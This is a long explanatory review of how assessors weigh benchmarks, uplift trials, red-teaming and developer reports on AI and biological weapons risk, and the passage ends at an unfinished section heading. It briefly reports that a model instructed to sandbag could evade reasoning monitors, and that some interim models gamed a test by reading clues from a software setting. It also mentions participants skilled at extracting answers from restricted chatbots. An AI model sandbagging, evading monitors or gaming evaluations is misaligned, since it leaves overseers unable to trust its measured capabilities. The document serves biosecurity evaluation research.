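# Combining benchmark, uplift-trial, red-team and developer evidence on whether AI aids biological weapons development

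## The question and the four kinds of evidence

Biological weapons use microbes or toxins to cause harm, and making one takes knowledge and laboratory skill that few people have. General-purpose AI systems such as ChatGPT can now answer advanced questions in biology. Since 2024, governments, international bodies and AI companies have tried to judge whether these systems enable more people to make such weapons. A direct test would be illegal and dangerous, so assessors use several kinds of indirect evidence, which do not always support the same conclusion.

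Two publications from February 2026 show the difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research review that over 100 experts helped to guide, was published on 3 February (Singer and Munga, 2026). It stated that AI systems match or exceed experts on many benchmarks of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers put to a model and score automatically, with no human user involved. Fifteen days later, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reported the largest public laboratory trial on the subject. The trial found that novices who had AI did not do significantly better than novices who had only the internet.

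The benchmark and trial results can both be correct, because they measure different things. The benchmarks tested models answering questions by themselves, while the trial tested people trying to complete a task. There is still some merit to the objections that the benchmarks exaggerate and that the trial was too small and its models too old. Neither kind of study directly addresses whether a biological attack has become more likely or more severe.

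### What uplift means

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much AI raises a person's chance of completing a task, compared with using only other resources such as the internet. If a student has a 10 per cent chance of finishing a procedure with a search engine, and a 15 per cent chance with both a search engine and a chatbot, the uplift is five percentage points. The same person cannot make a first attempt both with and without AI, so trials compare two groups and rely on random assignment to make them alike.

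Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer a ratio, performance with AI divided by performance without it, which for the student is 1.5. Ratios are easy to compare across tasks, but they hide the starting point, because a rise from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent and a rise from 20 to 100 per cent both give 5. If nobody could succeed without AI, the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that a model has given people a wholly new capability. In a small trial that sign could easily be false, because even if the true chance of success without AI is 2 per cent, a control group of twenty will have no successes about two times in three.

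How much AI aids weapons development depends largely on who uses it. A novice, with little or no training in laboratory biology, lacks nearly everything, while a trained biologist may lack one specialised technique. A state weapons programme can hire its own specialists and might use AI to work faster or to find new designs. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), reports that experts at a June 2025 roundtable distinguished between general-purpose models, which may lower barriers for a wide range of people, and specialised design tools, which may extend what sophisticated groups can attempt. Bengio and colleagues describe a continuing debate over which kind of user benefits more, and a trial with novices cannot settle it.

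AI may help by supplying information, assisting with planning, guiding someone through laboratory work, or supporting the whole process from first idea to finished weapon. Substantial help with one stage may still leave the overall chance of success low, because that chance is the product of the chances of getting through each stage. Suppose a project has three stages, with chances of 50, 50 and 1 per cent, giving an overall chance of 0.25 per cent. An AI system that made the first stage certain would double the overall chance to 0.5 per cent, which is an uplift ratio of 2 but still only one success in 200 attempts.

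Most trials compare people using AI with people using the internet, because a comparison with people who had no resources would credit AI with everything a search engine already offers. This baseline is becoming harder to hold steady. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that also builds benchmarks, warns in *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* that AI features are appearing in the everyday tools control groups use. A company deciding whether to release a new model might reasonably compare it with models already on the market instead, which would usually show a smaller uplift.

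### Ability, gain and risk

Suppose a new version of an app that answers questions about baking outscores professional pastry chefs on a written exam. The app's ability has risen, but home bakers who use it may still produce flat soufflés, because they do not know which question to ask or cannot tell by eye when the egg whites are ready. Even if the app does make them better bakers, the number of bakeries in town may not change, because rent may be what stops people from opening one.

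The first of these gaps has appeared in experiments. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet on biology tasks done at a computer. Yet the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices left some of the models' ability unused. Safeguards can widen the gap further. If a developer filters out dangerous answers, the model keeps the ability but ordinary users cannot reach it.

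NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) covers evaluations of models, safeguards and human performance, and states that "None of these evaluations directly measure biological risk." According to NTI, inferring a change in risk from a measured gain in ability requires a threat model, which specifies who the attacker is, in what setting they use the AI and by what path harm would follow. The inference also requires evidence that the measured ability would ease a real obstacle on that path or make the harm worse. A model's higher score on a knowledge test may therefore indicate little added risk from someone who still lacks materials, hands-on expertise or a laboratory. Risk can also change without any change in AI, for instance if more people want to attempt an attack.

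### The four evidence streams

An evidence stream is a body of studies that share a method. Assessments of AI and biological weapons draw mainly on four.

Benchmarks are the most common of the four kinds of evidence. Researchers observe a model's answers and often compare them with an expert baseline, the score of human specialists on the same questions. Developers, academics and specialist groups such as SecureBio write them. Epoch AI's review of developers' published model reports, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, reports that benchmarks made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. SecureBio puts the cost of creating a benchmark at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and running it on another model costs a fraction of that. Results can be ready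 before a model's release or within days of it.

In an uplift trial, researchers give some participants AI, withhold it from a control group, and compare how the two groups perform. Participants answer questions or write plans in computer-based trials and do the physical work in laboratory trials. Independent research groups and AI companies both run trials, and industry pays for some of the independent ones. The Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of AI developers, announced in *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* that it is funding a large laboratory study with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention. SecureBio estimates that a trial with enough participants to detect an effect costs millions of dollars.

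Trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory sessions in August 2025 and dated their paper February 2026. Security review can lengthen the wait. For example, the study that the Frontier Model Forum is funding can't be published until biosafety and national security experts have reviewed it. One participant in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable said that the research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and used models created in 2022.

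In expert red-teaming, specialists probe a model for dangerous help and judge what they obtain. The Frontier Model Forum, in its taxonomy of biological evaluations, stresses that the exchange is adaptive: an expert can follow up a half-useful answer, whereas a benchmark only scores it. Developers use their own staff, outside firms such as Deloitte, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The work mainly requires time from a small pool of people, usually in the weeks before a release. Vaccaro and colleagues object that most exercises end once harmful content appears, without comparing the result to what the same person could have done with a search engine. Many companies also publish only a terse summary, so others cannot repeat the exercise.

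Developers' own reports are the fourth kind of evidence. A company typically publishes one with a new model, describing the tests and safeguards it chose, so outsiders can read it for free on the day of release. The report mainly shows them what the company decided. Anthropic, for example, activated stronger protections for its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would uplift people with basic scientific training. This means the tests failed to exclude uplift, which is much weaker than finding that uplift had occurred. Developers' reports also repeat evidence of the other kinds, so a reader can mistakenly count the same benchmark result twice, once on its own and once as part of the company's assessment.

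### Proxy tasks and the limits on testing

Researchers in these studies use proxy tasks, which are harmless but resemble dangerous ones, rather than asking people to make a weapon. Bengio and colleagues give the examples of making pharmaceuticals and growing low-risk bacteria. They also explain that experimenting on real weapons work, or even publishing the results, might breach national security law or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons.

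American export controls complicate even the parts of this work done on paper. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) shows that if an evaluator shares certain unpublished biological information with a foreign colleague, the law treats it as an export to that colleague's country, even if both work in the same San Francisco office. Under the rules as of December 2025, some information could go to nationals of many allied countries without a licence. In other cases a licence could take a month or more, while companies tried to complete their evaluations in weeks. A company that needs a licence can delay its release, keep foreign specialists off the team, or test less.

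Researchers also withhold results because of information hazards, the danger that a published finding will help someone do harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends publishing general methods and main findings, sharing full threat models only within trusted networks, and keeping specific weaknesses of models private. How much evaluators publish may depend on what they found. Some experts want more openness when a company argues that its model lacks a dangerous ability. If the model has crossed a capability threshold, a level that the developer has said will trigger stronger safeguards, the evaluators may publish little beyond an overall risk level. Outsiders would then see more about how evaluators reached reassuring results than about how they reached alarming ones.

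Researchers mostly do not know how well a proxy represents the real task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest measuring how similar tasks are, and accepting a proxy only if performance on it predicts performance on comparable tasks that researchers have not yet used. As a minimum, they propose that the proxy explain more than a quarter of the variation in those results. This check is useful, but researchers can run it only on other safe tasks, so applying the results to the dangerous task remains an extrapolation.

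### Weighing and combining

Food-safety regulators have long had to draw conclusions from animal experiments, laboratory measurements and studies of people, none of which settles a question alone. In *Guidance on the use of the weight of evidence approach in scientific assessments*, Hardy, Benford and colleagues (2017) set out a three-step method for the European Food Safety Authority. Assessors first assemble the evidence by selecting studies and grouping similar ones. They then weigh each piece, and finally integrate the pieces to judge how much they support each possible answer.

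How much weight a piece of evidence deserves depends mainly on its reliability and relevance. Reliability is how well a study measured what it set out to measure, and relevance is how close that is to the question at hand. A benchmark may give a precise and repeatable score for a model's knowledge but be only loosely relevant to whether a novice could carry out a procedure. A laboratory trial is much closer to that question, but its estimate will be imprecise if few participants finish. Hardy and colleagues add consistency, the extent to which different pieces of evidence are compatible after allowing for their reliability and relevance. By that standard, the two results of February 2026 conflict less than they appear to.

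Hardy and colleagues also point out that some evidence can answer a question alone, while other evidence can do so only in combination. Hazard and exposure are their example of the second kind, since a toxic chemical poisons no one if no one eats it. When the question is risk, evidence about AI and biological weapons largely has to be combined too. An assessor needs both a model's exam score and a novice's success rate, along with some knowledge of who might attempt an attack and what other obstacles they would face, so averaging the two results would make no sense.

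Integration is implicit when assessors read all the evidence, form an overall view and publish it without the steps that led to it. Often the report describes the benchmarks, then the trials, then the developers' decisions, and then states a conclusion. Hardy and colleagues count such a list as integration, because anyone who reaches a conclusion must have combined the evidence somehow, though under an earlier classification it involved no attempt at integration. The conclusion may be sound, but readers cannot tell whether one large trial outweighed five benchmarks or hardly counted, or how far a new trial should change the conclusion. Explicit integration combines the kinds of evidence by stated rules, so that others can trace the effect of each study and dispute it.

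### SecureBio's ranking

SecureBio has proposed one way to rank the evidence. Theoretical arguments are in the lowest tier. They were easy to produce and won the field its early attention and funding, but they rarely persuade sceptics. Next come evaluations of models, which include both benchmarks and experts questioning a model over many turns. Real-world uplift studies rank above them. Actual incidents and near-misses are at the top, although even these might not be conclusive. SecureBio guesses that the first offenders would be people who were almost capable already, which would make it hard to prove that AI made the difference. Demonstrations, such as a striking transcript, have no tier of their own because they mainly present evidence from elsewhere. Developers' reports have no separate tier either.

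The author mainly aims to defend the second tier. Researchers can repeat an evaluation for every new model, whereas a large trial might happen once a year. The author compares these evaluations to test-tube studies, which every drug company runs even though nobody treats them as clinical trials. A poor score can also help rule out a danger, provided the testers made a serious effort to draw out the model's full ability (elicitation). But the author warns that wrongly clearing a dangerous model does far more harm than wrongly suspecting a safe one.

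SecureBio develops benchmarks and so has an interest in the argument, but its point about cost and speed is hard to dispute. Its more ambitious proposal is to find benchmark results that track uplift in trials, then use them as a cheaper substitute for trials. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a similar approach, using a regression to predict the uplift ratio from a model's scores on several benchmarks and keeping human trials for spot checks and for cases where the forecast looks worrying. Estimating such a regression requires results from many trials on different models, but SecureBio's author counted only one real-world trial, that of Hong and colleagues, as large enough to qualify.

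The ranking of studies should also take sample size into account. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot in which novices attempted a complex procedure with or without a chatbot, but there were too few participants for a statistically significant result. Ranking studies by method alone would place that pilot above every benchmark.

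## Benchmarks: what a high score shows and what it leaves open

How much weight a benchmark deserves depends on who wrote the questions, how the models answered them and which people the models were compared with. The Virology Capabilities Test is a useful example because SecureBio, which created it, took unusual care over each of these. Epoch AI counts it among the three biology benchmarks that developers report most often.

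### How SecureBio built its virology test

According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. The experts were virologists with at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and nearly six on average. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions, with neither writers nor reviewers knowing each other's names, and SecureBio discarded any question that a non-expert could answer by searching the web. This left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image. Each describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The test focuses on methods with both beneficial and harmful uses, but SecureBio left out a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous.

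These questions can take several formats, the most familiar being multiple choice with one right answer. SecureBio recommends a stricter format, in which the model must select every correct statement from a list and none of the others. Epoch AI notes that this format was even harder for models than answering in their own words.

The format can change what a reader concludes. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example. When OpenAI released its model o3 in April 2025, it reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent in the single-answer format. SecureBio later ran both models in the stricter format, and o3 scored 44 per cent while o1 scored 35 per cent. OpenAI's version had a slightly different set of questions, so the format may not explain everything, but the easier test had probably hidden a real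 improvement.

To get a human score for comparison, SecureBio gave virologists internet access and asked each of them to answer a subset of questions matched to their declared areas of expertise. The virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on their subsets, while o3 scored 43.8 per cent on the whole test.

### What "outperformed 94 per cent of virologists" means

SecureBio's best-known finding is that o3 outperformed 94 per cent of the virologists. SecureBio compared the model with each virologist separately, on the questions that person had answered. These questions matched the virologist's own field, so the comparison favoured the humans. But o3 got more than half of the questions wrong, so someone relying on it would often have received at least partly mistaken advice.

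The difference in knowledge is probably smaller than the difference in scores, because all-or-nothing marking magnifies small differences. If every question listed five statements and each judgement was independent, someone who judged 74 per cent of the statements correctly would get about 22 per cent of the questions right, and someone who judged 85 per cent correctly would get about 44 per cent. These results are close to the scores of the virologists and o3 respectively, so a model can double the experts' score without knowing nearly twice as much.

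An answer counts as correct if it matches what a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio suggests that models do well because their training data contain the consensus of the whole field, while one specialist knows only part of it. A laboratory that pooled the opinions of several colleagues might also score higher than most of them would individually. SecureBio noticed a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the answer key, and one cannot tell from the score alone whether the model or the key was wrong.

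In the test's questions, somebody has also already noticed the problem, picked out the relevant details and taken a usable photograph, and a newcomer might never get that far. SecureBio accepts that asking such detailed questions takes expertise, but replies that manuals, tutorials and the models themselves can bring a newcomer to the point of needing expert help. That is plausible, but the test provides no evidence for it because no newcomers take part. Zhang and colleagues addressed this gap by having novices use models on biology benchmarks, as the next section describes.

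### A simpler test and an agentic one

LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, is a broader set of multiple-choice questions on tasks such as interpreting figures and designing procedures. For one part, ProtocolQA, FutureHouse introduced errors into public laboratory protocols and asked models to find them. Epoch AI doubts that these artificial errors resemble the ones people make. It adds that an attacker could look up the correct protocol, which makes it unclear what the test measures.

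OpenAI removed the answer options from ProtocolQA, so that models had to write their own answers, and built another test, TroubleshootingBench, from unpublished material. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 procedures they had used themselves, changed several steps in any that came from a publication, and wrote three questions about each. Twelve other experts took the test, and OpenAI set its threshold at the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4 per cent. With only twelve scores, the threshold depends on the top two or three.

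Written answers need a grader, which can introduce errors. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) at RAND, an American research institute, studied an automated grader in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*. They concluded that its accuracy needed more rigorous study before anyone could be sure it worked.

In an agentic test, the model carries out a task with software tools instead of answering a question. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three tasks: writing code to operate a laboratory robot, designing DNA fragments for assembly, and evading the screening of DNA orders. A program checked the results. Between 9 and 13 biologists attempted each task, with a five-hour limit per task. They averaged 33 per cent on fragment design, 22 per cent on screening and 20 per cent on the robot. Every model beat the median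 biologist on every task for which it produced a usable score, though several refused the screening task entirely.

The biologists may not have shown their full ability. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an expert would normally do some of this work by hand or with a dedicated design tool, and that several lost marks through programming mistakes. Only nine people tried the robot task, and the margin of error on their score runs from nearly zero to about 40 per cent. The weakest model scored 51 per cent, so the models' lead on that task looks real, but part of it comes from better programming.

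Liu and colleagues then tried the robot task in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high model wrote the code for three DNA assemblies, with a person passing any error messages back to it, and all three worked. The model did better than in simulation, probably because it had not always checked its work in the simulator. Here the benchmark understated what the model could do with a little human help.

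### Scores in 2026

Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test have kept rising. SecureBio ran the test on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a result for that model's successor. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored higher than any model SecureBio had tested before.

| Model | Score (per cent) | Share of virologists outperformed | Source |
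|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6 | 75 per cent | SecureBio |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6 | 81 per cent | SecureBio |
| o3 | 43.8 | 94 per cent | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.0 | all | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 54 | all | SecureBio |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.8 | not stated | OpenAI |

Small differences between these scores should be interpreted cautiously. SecureBio reports a margin of 0.3 points for GPT-5.5, which appears to describe how much the score varied across repeated runs of the same test. Treating the 322 questions as a sample of all the practical problems virologists face adds an uncertainty of about five points either way. Rankings against human experts can be even less reliable. On another SecureBio test, GPT-5.5 outscored every expert except one, who had answered only two questions.

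Newer models do not improve on every benchmark. Astra scored 61.6 per cent on a SecureBio test of rare specialist knowledge, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.6 per cent. On TroubleshootingBench, Astra scored 48.4 per cent, well above the expert threshold.

### Saturation and item response theory

A benchmark is saturated when most models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI judged in June 2025 that LAB-Bench was largely saturated. Developers sometimes use the word more loosely, as when Anthropic called the virology test saturated because its model had outscored the human experts. Epoch AI considers this a mistake, since the best score at the time was only 43.8 per cent. OpenAI now suggests that TroubleshootingBench may be approaching saturation and is considering retiring it. Once a model has outscored every expert, further comparison with experts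 adds little, but the questions that models still get wrong can separate one model from another.

Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study from August, looked beneath the total scores at individual tasks. They used item response theory, a statistical method that examiners developed for human tests. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, set out a common version, in which the probability P of a correct answer is

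P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The question's discrimination, a, is how sharply that chance rises as ability passes difficulty.

On an easy question, with a difficulty of −3 and a discrimination of 1, two models with abilities of 1 and 2 have 98 and 99 per cent chances of success, so their answers reveal almost nothing about which model is better. On a question with a difficulty of 1.5 and the same discrimination, the chances are 38 and 62 per cent. If that question's discrimination were 3, the chances would be 18 and 82 per cent. For multiple-choice questions, *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) adds a floor for guessing, such as 25 per cent where there are four options.

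Ellison and colleagues found that many of the benchmark tasks no longer distinguish between models. A set of harder tasks still does, and recent gains are mainly in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risk. Such gains can be easy to miss in a total score. Suppose that every recent model solves the same 70 of a benchmark's 100 tasks. If an older model solves 5 of the other 30 and its successor solves 15, the total rises only from 75 to 85, although the newer model solves three times as many of the hard tasks.

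The RAND result is good evidence that models' recent progress extends beyond easy questions, but weaker evidence about how dangerous they are. The method measures how hard a task is for the test-takers, and a task that is hard for models may not be what holds an attacker back. The link between the hard tasks and real risk is also theoretical.

Estimates for individual questions can be unstable too, because researchers have far fewer models to test than an examination board has students. Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and compared the results. On one safety benchmark, the 25 questions that discriminated best between models in the first half kept only 28 per cent of their estimated discrimination in the second. A statistical correction raised that to 68 per cent.

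Outsiders can do this kind of analysis only if they have each model's answer to each question. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing this data. It identifies questions in an older general-knowledge benchmark on which some models did worse despite doing well on the rest. One possible cause is a wrong answer key, which a total score would not reveal.

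### What pushes a score up or down

Leaked answers raise scores. If a question or its source was in a model's training data, the model may simply recall the answer, which is why OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench from unpublished procedures. Testing software can also give away clues. In one OpenAI test, now retired, models had to predict which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told that only one would. OpenAI found that some interim versions of its models had inferred this from the name of a software setting. If naming the right protein was enough to score, a model with no knowledge of biochemistry could use that clue to reach 20 per cent by guessing, two-thirds of the way to OpenAI's threshold of 30 per cent.

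Weak elicitation lowers scores, and a model may do much better with more time to reason, better instructions or the right tools. OpenAI's notes on an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 describe running capability tests at maximum reasoning effort to obtain an upper bound. Reed and colleagues note that OpenAI's earlier report on o3 called such results a lower bound. That seems the safer reading, because a determined user might find a better way to use the model than simply choosing its highest reasoning setting.

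Refusals also lower scores and are hard to correct for. OpenAI's adjustment for refusals raises Astra's score on TroubleshootingBench from 48.4 to 63.5 per cent, which implies that Astra declined about a quarter of the questions. The adjustment assumes that it would have done equally well on the questions it declined. On a SecureBio test about human pathogens, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused over 90 per cent of the questions but had one of the highest scores on the rest. Those remaining questions are so few and unusual that results on them do not reliably show how it would have done on the whole test.

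A model might also underperform deliberately, which evaluators call sandbagging. OpenAI reports that when it pushed Astra to do this, the model could evade the systems that monitor its reasoning. This shows that Astra can sandbag when instructed, but is not evidence that it did so in its biology tests. Item response theory offers a partial check, because a model is unlikely to fail easy questions while passing hard ones if it is answering normally. Rivera and colleagues caught at least 80 per cent of cases where they had told models to change their behaviour on selected questions, but also flagged 10 per cent of ordinary models. Their experiment used a safety benchmark about refusing harmful requests. A model that held back evenly on every question could still look normal unless the tester had an earlier score for comparison.

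Benchmarks that poorly resemble real work can overstate or understate a model's usefulness. Written questions mostly leave out physical skills learned through practice, so a high score may overstate how useful a model would be in the laboratory. Cai (2025) notes in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that the virology test measures only a single exchange, so its scores may understate the help available over a longer conversation.

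### Why a low score can be more informative

Epoch AI argues that poor results on biology benchmarks are a good sign that a model adds little risk, while good results are highly ambiguous. A model that could guide a newcomer through difficult laboratory work should be able to answer questions about that work, so a low score is strong evidence that it can't provide such guidance. A high score is weaker evidence that it can, because users may not learn what the model knows.

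As an invented example, suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model could give a novice dangerous help. Suppose also that a model with that ability would pass the benchmark 95 per cent of the time, and a model without it 60 per cent of the time. A pass would raise the assessor's estimate only to 28 per cent, because models without the ability often pass too, while a fail would cut it to 3 per cent.

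A failed test is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to elicit the model's abilities. If they made little effort, a dangerous model might pass only 60 per cent of the time and a harmless one 40 per cent. A fail would then lower the estimated probability that the model is dangerous only from 20 to 14 per cent. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, would weaken the evidence in a similar way. The test must also measure something that the dangerous ability requires. A model that fails to spot planted errors in a protocol could still be dangerous if the user can find the correct version online.

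Leading models now pass the older tests, so those tests no longer provide reassurance. OpenAI now bases its argument on a higher capability threshold, which it calls Critical, and on harder tests in which models predict the results of laboratory experiments. Astra scored below the provisional threshold on all four current tests. On three of them, OpenAI also tested a version trained to be helpful without refusing, which fell short too. This addresses the concern that refusals lowered the scores on those three tests, but not every other weakness in elicitation. OpenAI acknowledges that the thresholds for three of the tests were difficult to set, and it based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra's low scores are therefore stronger evidence that it lacks these particular skills than that it lacks every route to Critical capability.

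### What readers need in order to judge a score

A reader can make these judgements only if the developer explains what it did. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its 28 criteria, in six groups, concern the quality of the reporting, so a bad test could satisfy them if it were fully described.

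| What STREAM asks developers to report | What a reader cannot weigh without it |
|---|---|
| The relevant threat, the results that would signal concern, and an example question | Whether the test resembles anything an attacker would need to do |
| The number and type of questions, and the grading method | How precise the score is, and how much guessing or poor grading could affect it |
| The exact model version, active safeguards and elicitation methods | Whether a low score reflects inability, refusal or too little effort |
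| Typical scores, margins of error and results under other conditions | Whether a difference between models is larger than chance |
| The human experts' background, scores and working conditions | What "better than experts" means |
| The overall conclusion, and the evidence that would have changed it | Whether the scores influenced the decision |

Reed and colleagues applied the STREAM standard to reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published in spring 2025, before the standard existed. None of the three companies gave an example question or a full account of elicitation. Google DeepMind also left out human scores to compare with Gemini 2.5 Pro's. When Reed and colleagues added human scores from other publications, the model scored higher than experts on three tests and roughly the same on the other three. The comparison was imperfect because the experts had taken the virology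 test in a harder format than Gemini had.

Security concerns can justify some of these gaps in reporting. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer show sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish that body's statement about them. Security is a weaker reason for omitting margins of error or the number of questions.

None of the three reports gave concrete conditions that would have changed the company's conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but a reader could not tell what combination of results would have changed its overall judgement.

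## Controlled trials of planning and computer-based tasks

Computer-based uplift trials measure how much a person gains from using a model, which even a fully reported benchmark score cannot show. The first of these trials, in early 2024, found little or no gain, while those from 2025 and 2026 found large gains. The models, tasks and safeguards all changed in between.

### RAND's trial of attack planning

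Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) called *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* a red-team study because the participants played attackers. It was also a controlled trial, since the RAND researchers randomly chose which teams could use a chatbot.

Twelve three-person teams each wrote a plan for a biological attack, with three teams working on each of four fictional scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two unnamed chatbots from summer 2023. The researchers suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone used to working with language models, so most teams were not novices. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

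Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, judged the plans on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The biologists scored biological feasibility, B, and the security experts scored operational feasibility, O. They gave provisional scores, met to discuss their disagreements, and then gave final ones. Mouton and colleagues combined the two into a viability score, V:

V = √(B × O)

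This formula penalises lopsided plans. A plan that scores 3 on both counts has a viability of 3, and one that scores 5 and 1 has a viability of only 2.2, even though the ordinary average is 3 for both.

The teams with chatbots averaged 3.30 and those without averaged 3.52. This gap of 0.22 points could easily be chance, since about 64 per cent of such trials would produce a gap at least that large if chatbots made no difference. The published test statistic implies a 95 per cent interval of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points for the effect of having a chatbot. On this evidence, a large average benefit is unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

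Mouton and colleagues estimated that they could have detected a difference of about one point, but a true effect of that size would have reached statistical significance only about half the time. They also wrote that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times larger. The sample would need to be closer to twenty times larger under the usual rule that halving an effect quadruples the sample needed.

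The trial was insensitive mainly because its twelve teams differed so much, with viability scores ranging from 1.98 to 5.11. The researchers also ran three more teams, all with chatbots. Two had little experience of either biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last of the fifteen. The third was skilled at getting answers out of restricted chatbots and scored highest, at 5.24, but Mouton and colleagues credited this mainly to the team's careful reading of published research. Its plan also skipped the experts' discussion, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. No plan reached the satisfactory range of the scale.

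### How refusals can hide an effect

The RAND teams used chatbots with their safeguards in place. One chatbot refused many detailed questions, especially about biology, and its users went back to searching the web. The other refused less often, but its safeguards still slowed the teams down. A team whose chatbot refuses the important questions works under nearly the same conditions as the control group.

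As an invented example, suppose a chatbot would raise a plan's score by one point if it answered every question, but it refuses 70 per cent of the questions that matter. If the benefit shrinks in proportion, the gain is only 0.3 points, which a trial with twelve teams would have little chance of detecting.

Refusals are part of the answer if an assessor wants to know what people could get from those products in 2023. But they confound any estimate of how much the underlying models could contribute, because the trial cannot distinguish models that lacked useful knowledge from models that had it and withheld it.

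Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested models without safeguards, and wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". They still concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the ability of the models available in summer 2023, which is more than the trial could show. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) made a related objection to RAND's public statement that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, pointing out that the trial had tested only plans.

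### OpenAI's trial with experts and students

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists who had PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 as well as the internet, which made four groups of 25. The biologists with GPT-4 used a research version that answered dangerous questions directly instead of refusing, and the students with GPT-4 used the standard version.

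Participants worked alone on five written tasks, each about a different stage of creating a biological threat. They typically spent 20 to 30 minutes on each. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Completeness scores rose by 0.82 and 0.41, respectively. People with GPT-4 were no faster, and their answers were no more original. OpenAI notes that some of the gain in completeness may be stylistic, because a chatbot writes down everything relevant while a person searching the web often does not.

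None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of tests it ran. Twenty tests at the usual 5 per cent level would produce about one false positive on average, even if there were no real differences. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests, so each of twenty tests would have to meet a level of 0.25 per cent. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if total accuracy had been its only test.

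The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the correction needless and inappropriate. He has a good case if OpenAI chose total accuracy as its main measure from the start, because a single planned test needs no correction. But if OpenAI picked the most striking of many measures, the correction was a sensible protection against flukes. OpenAI noted that in this field a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm, which is a reason to set a looser standard. The choice of standard doesn't change the estimated gain of 0.88 points.

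The trial was also too small to detect moderate effects. With 25 people in each group, a conventional test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores vary), which statisticians usually call large. Walsh also criticised the scoring, which gave no credit for correct later steps to anyone who missed an early one. This mimics a real project, in which an early failure can stop everything, but it may have hidden partial help from GPT-4.

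The biologists gained more than three times as much as the students, but they also had the version that did not refuse. According to one automated check, refusals appeared in about 10 per cent of the students' conversations and 1 per cent of the biologists'. The trial cannot separate the effects of expertise and refusals, so it does not establish that AI helps experts most. OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the two groups.

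### Anthropic's trial of acquisition planning

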